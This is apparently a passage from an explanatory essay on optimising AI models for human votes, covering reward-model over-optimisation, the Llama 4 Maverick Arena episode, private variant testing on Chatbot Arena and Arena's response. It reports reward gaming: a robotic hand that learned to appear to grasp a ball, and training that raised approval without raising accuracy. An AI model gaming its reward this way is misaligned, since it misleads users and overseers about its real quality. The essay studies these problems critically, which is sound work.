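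The example simplifies an older result. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a similar argument about AI in 2020. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), they argued that optimising a measure that leaves out some relevant features can, under certain conditions, cause an unlimited loss. The loss in the table is limited because √h cannot fall below zero.

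The result depends on several assumptions:

- Total effort is fixed. If it doubled and all of it went into v, users would gain 1.41, as much as they did at the start, although an even split would give them 2.
- The two qualities compete for effort. Some work improves both, such as training in reasoning that makes explanations clearer and more accurate.
- Voters notice nothing of h. If it counted half as much in votes as it does for users, the developer would get its best score by putting 20% of its effort into h, and users would gain 1.34.
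- The developer cares only about votes. Real developers also have benchmarks, paying customers and regulators to think about.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured a related effect in training. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised an assistant against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check its answers.

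One method of optimising was *best-of-n*, in which the assistant writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed a simple curve:

Gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the assistant's usual ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors eat into them. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve gives:

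| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking from 10. Gao and colleagues chose the form of their curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still fit for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the formula was different, but the result still rose and then fell.

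They suggest two main causes. First, a reward model makes random errors, so the highest score it gives is partly due to luck. These errors alone would make the gains smaller than they look, but would not reverse them. The reversal probably comes from the second cause, which is answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after the extra length has stopped helping.

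Larger reward models and more data both helped. Later attempts to avoid the problem have partly succeeded. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train an assistant on preference judgements without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not remove the pattern and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that, in theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. The paper's experiments, which used prompts from Arena, fitted this pattern closely. It also cites methods that reduce over-optimisation, such as combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers cautiously.

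All three studies used a model as the standard of a good answer, so they measure the gap between a reward model and the judgements it imitates. Better data can narrow that gap. A second gap lies between those judgements and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves this one out, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model that predicted every vote perfectly would still have given that hand a high score. Wen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the second gap, because training raised people's approval but barely changed accuracy.

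### Llama 4 Maverick

Public rankings give developers a similar target. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. The version that anyone could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when Arena tested it some days later (The Decoder, 2025).

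Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as Arena expected, and should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

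Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain little of the gap between it and the version ranked 32nd. Voters may have liked its tone, which the adjustment did not cover, or it may have been better at conversation. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many of the scores were close together. But whatever the reason voters liked the experimental version, a reader who chose Maverick for its second place got a different model from the one they had ranked.

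Arena said at the time that it was updating its policies. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score at launch for a model it has not fully released must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

### Testing many variants in private

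The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They examined 2 million battles and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, and they say their experience of submitting those models prompted the study.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted private model variants on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 by asking the anonymous models in battles who had made them. It attributed 27 to Meta, in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their maker. A developer could see each variant's score, release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

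Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Judging by the margins in the November 2026 table, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 10 equal variants would then score about 9 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 12 points too high. These errors are small compared with the leaderboard's full range of scores, but larger than the 7 points between first and second place.

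Singh and colleagues' own simulation suggests a much larger effect, but they report it inconsistently: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They also ran two tests on the site itself:

| Models entered | Scores | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

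The first difference is due to chance, since the copies were identical. The second is 38 points, with a margin of error of about 34, so voters probably did prefer one version, though perhaps by much less.

### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives a developer prompts from real users. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants on the site from one to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

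Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be removed than proprietary ones (about 88% versus 80%). Removing models can affect scores as well as access to data. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while users' requests were changing put the others in the wrong order.

Past prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data:

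| Arena data in the mixture | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with answers scored by an LLM judge. It did not improve the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Singh and colleagues call this overfitting. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to answer ordinary users' questions better, which MMLU does not measure.

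### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations and disputed most of the claims:

| Criticism | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing was an unstated policy | The policy had been public since March 2024 |
| It favoured a few large companies | Any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and Cohere had tested nine models in 2025 |
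| Choosing the best variant could add 100 points | The simulation's authors chose its spread arbitrarily. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes come in |
| Identical models got different scores | The margins of error overlapped |
| Arena data improved performance by 112% | The test used an LLM judge, not human votes |
| Open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard | The figure left out open-weight models such as Llama, and the true share was 40.9% |
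| Large companies' models appeared more often | Arena shows the best models more often to give users a better experience |

Arena is probably right about the size of the gain from luck. Its figure of 11 points is close to the 14 points that the standard error above implies for 50 equally good variants. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

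The reply about identical models doesn't answer the objection. Overlapping margins mean that the difference between the scores could be luck, and a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that luck. On openness, LMSYS (2024) had promised to make its selection of models public, but Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing models privately, and the right to do so is of limited use if few people know about it.

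Arena first responded publicly that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this response left out the developer's choice among variants, and asked for a note beside each leading model with the number of variants its developer had tried.

### What Arena changed

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after its release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

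The rule on new votes now applies however many variants a developer tested, although the policy no longer says how many new votes are enough. The commitment on data has become weaker, since the policy now promises only portions of the data.

Arena has not met Singh and colleagues' two main demands, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants. They suggested a limit of three at a time. Arena still shares those scores privately and sets no fixed limit. New votes remove the luck from a published score, but readers still can't tell from it how hard a developer worked to please Arena's voters.

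### How Arena makes money

Arena launched its paid evaluation service for AI developers and other companies in September 2025. Customers received samples of the underlying feedback along with the evaluations. By January 2026 they were using the service at an annual rate of more than $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That month Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

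Constantin notes that Arena's annualised revenue of $100 million in June depends on customer usage, so it is not guaranteed to recur. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, writes that users' votes help to sustain "a free and independent platform".

Arena earns money from the kind of company it ranks and also needs the public to trust its rankings. These incentives are not evidence that it has favoured a customer. Publishing all the votes would let outsiders recompute the scores, but it would not reveal any bias in how Arena chose which models to show users.

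### Is it harmless to make models that people like better?

Arena argues that any sizeable rise in a score must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is largely right for qualities voters can see. If a developer tests 27 variants and releases the one that writes the clearest letters, a tenant who asks for a letter to their landlord gets a clearer one. The extra votes reflect a real improvement, which will show up again in new votes.

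But the argument also depends on the hidden qualities not getting worse, and votes can't show whether they have. Liang and colleagues' two shopping assistants got almost the same ratings before users knew the outcome, but far more users of the one trained on immediate ratings wanted to return what they bought. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test that relied on users' approval. In both cases, a developer could have truthfully said that people liked the model and still have been wrong to release it.

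The evidence from public leaderboards is milder. In Arena's factuality results, preference scores rose at nearly every company, but accuracy mostly didn't keep pace. Under the effort model, this could happen if developers' total effort is growing but most of the increase goes into what voters notice. Users might then be better off each year but gain less than they could have. The results don't show what developers were aiming at, so other explanations are possible.

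Developers could test whether aiming for votes harms other qualities. A company with 27 variants of one model already knows how many votes each received, and it could also measure each variant's accuracy and whether it reports its own work honestly. If the most popular variants did as well as the rest, aiming for votes would look fairly safe for those qualities. If they did worse, the company would know how much accuracy or honesty it was giving up for a higher rank.

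A minimum standard would limit the loss in the meantime. In the effort model, a developer that must spend at least a quarter of its effort on the hidden quality, and spends the rest chasing votes, gives its users 1.37 of the possible 1.41. To enforce the standard, someone would have to measure the hidden quality, and the developer would still have no reason to work on any quality that voters don't reward and the standard doesn't require.
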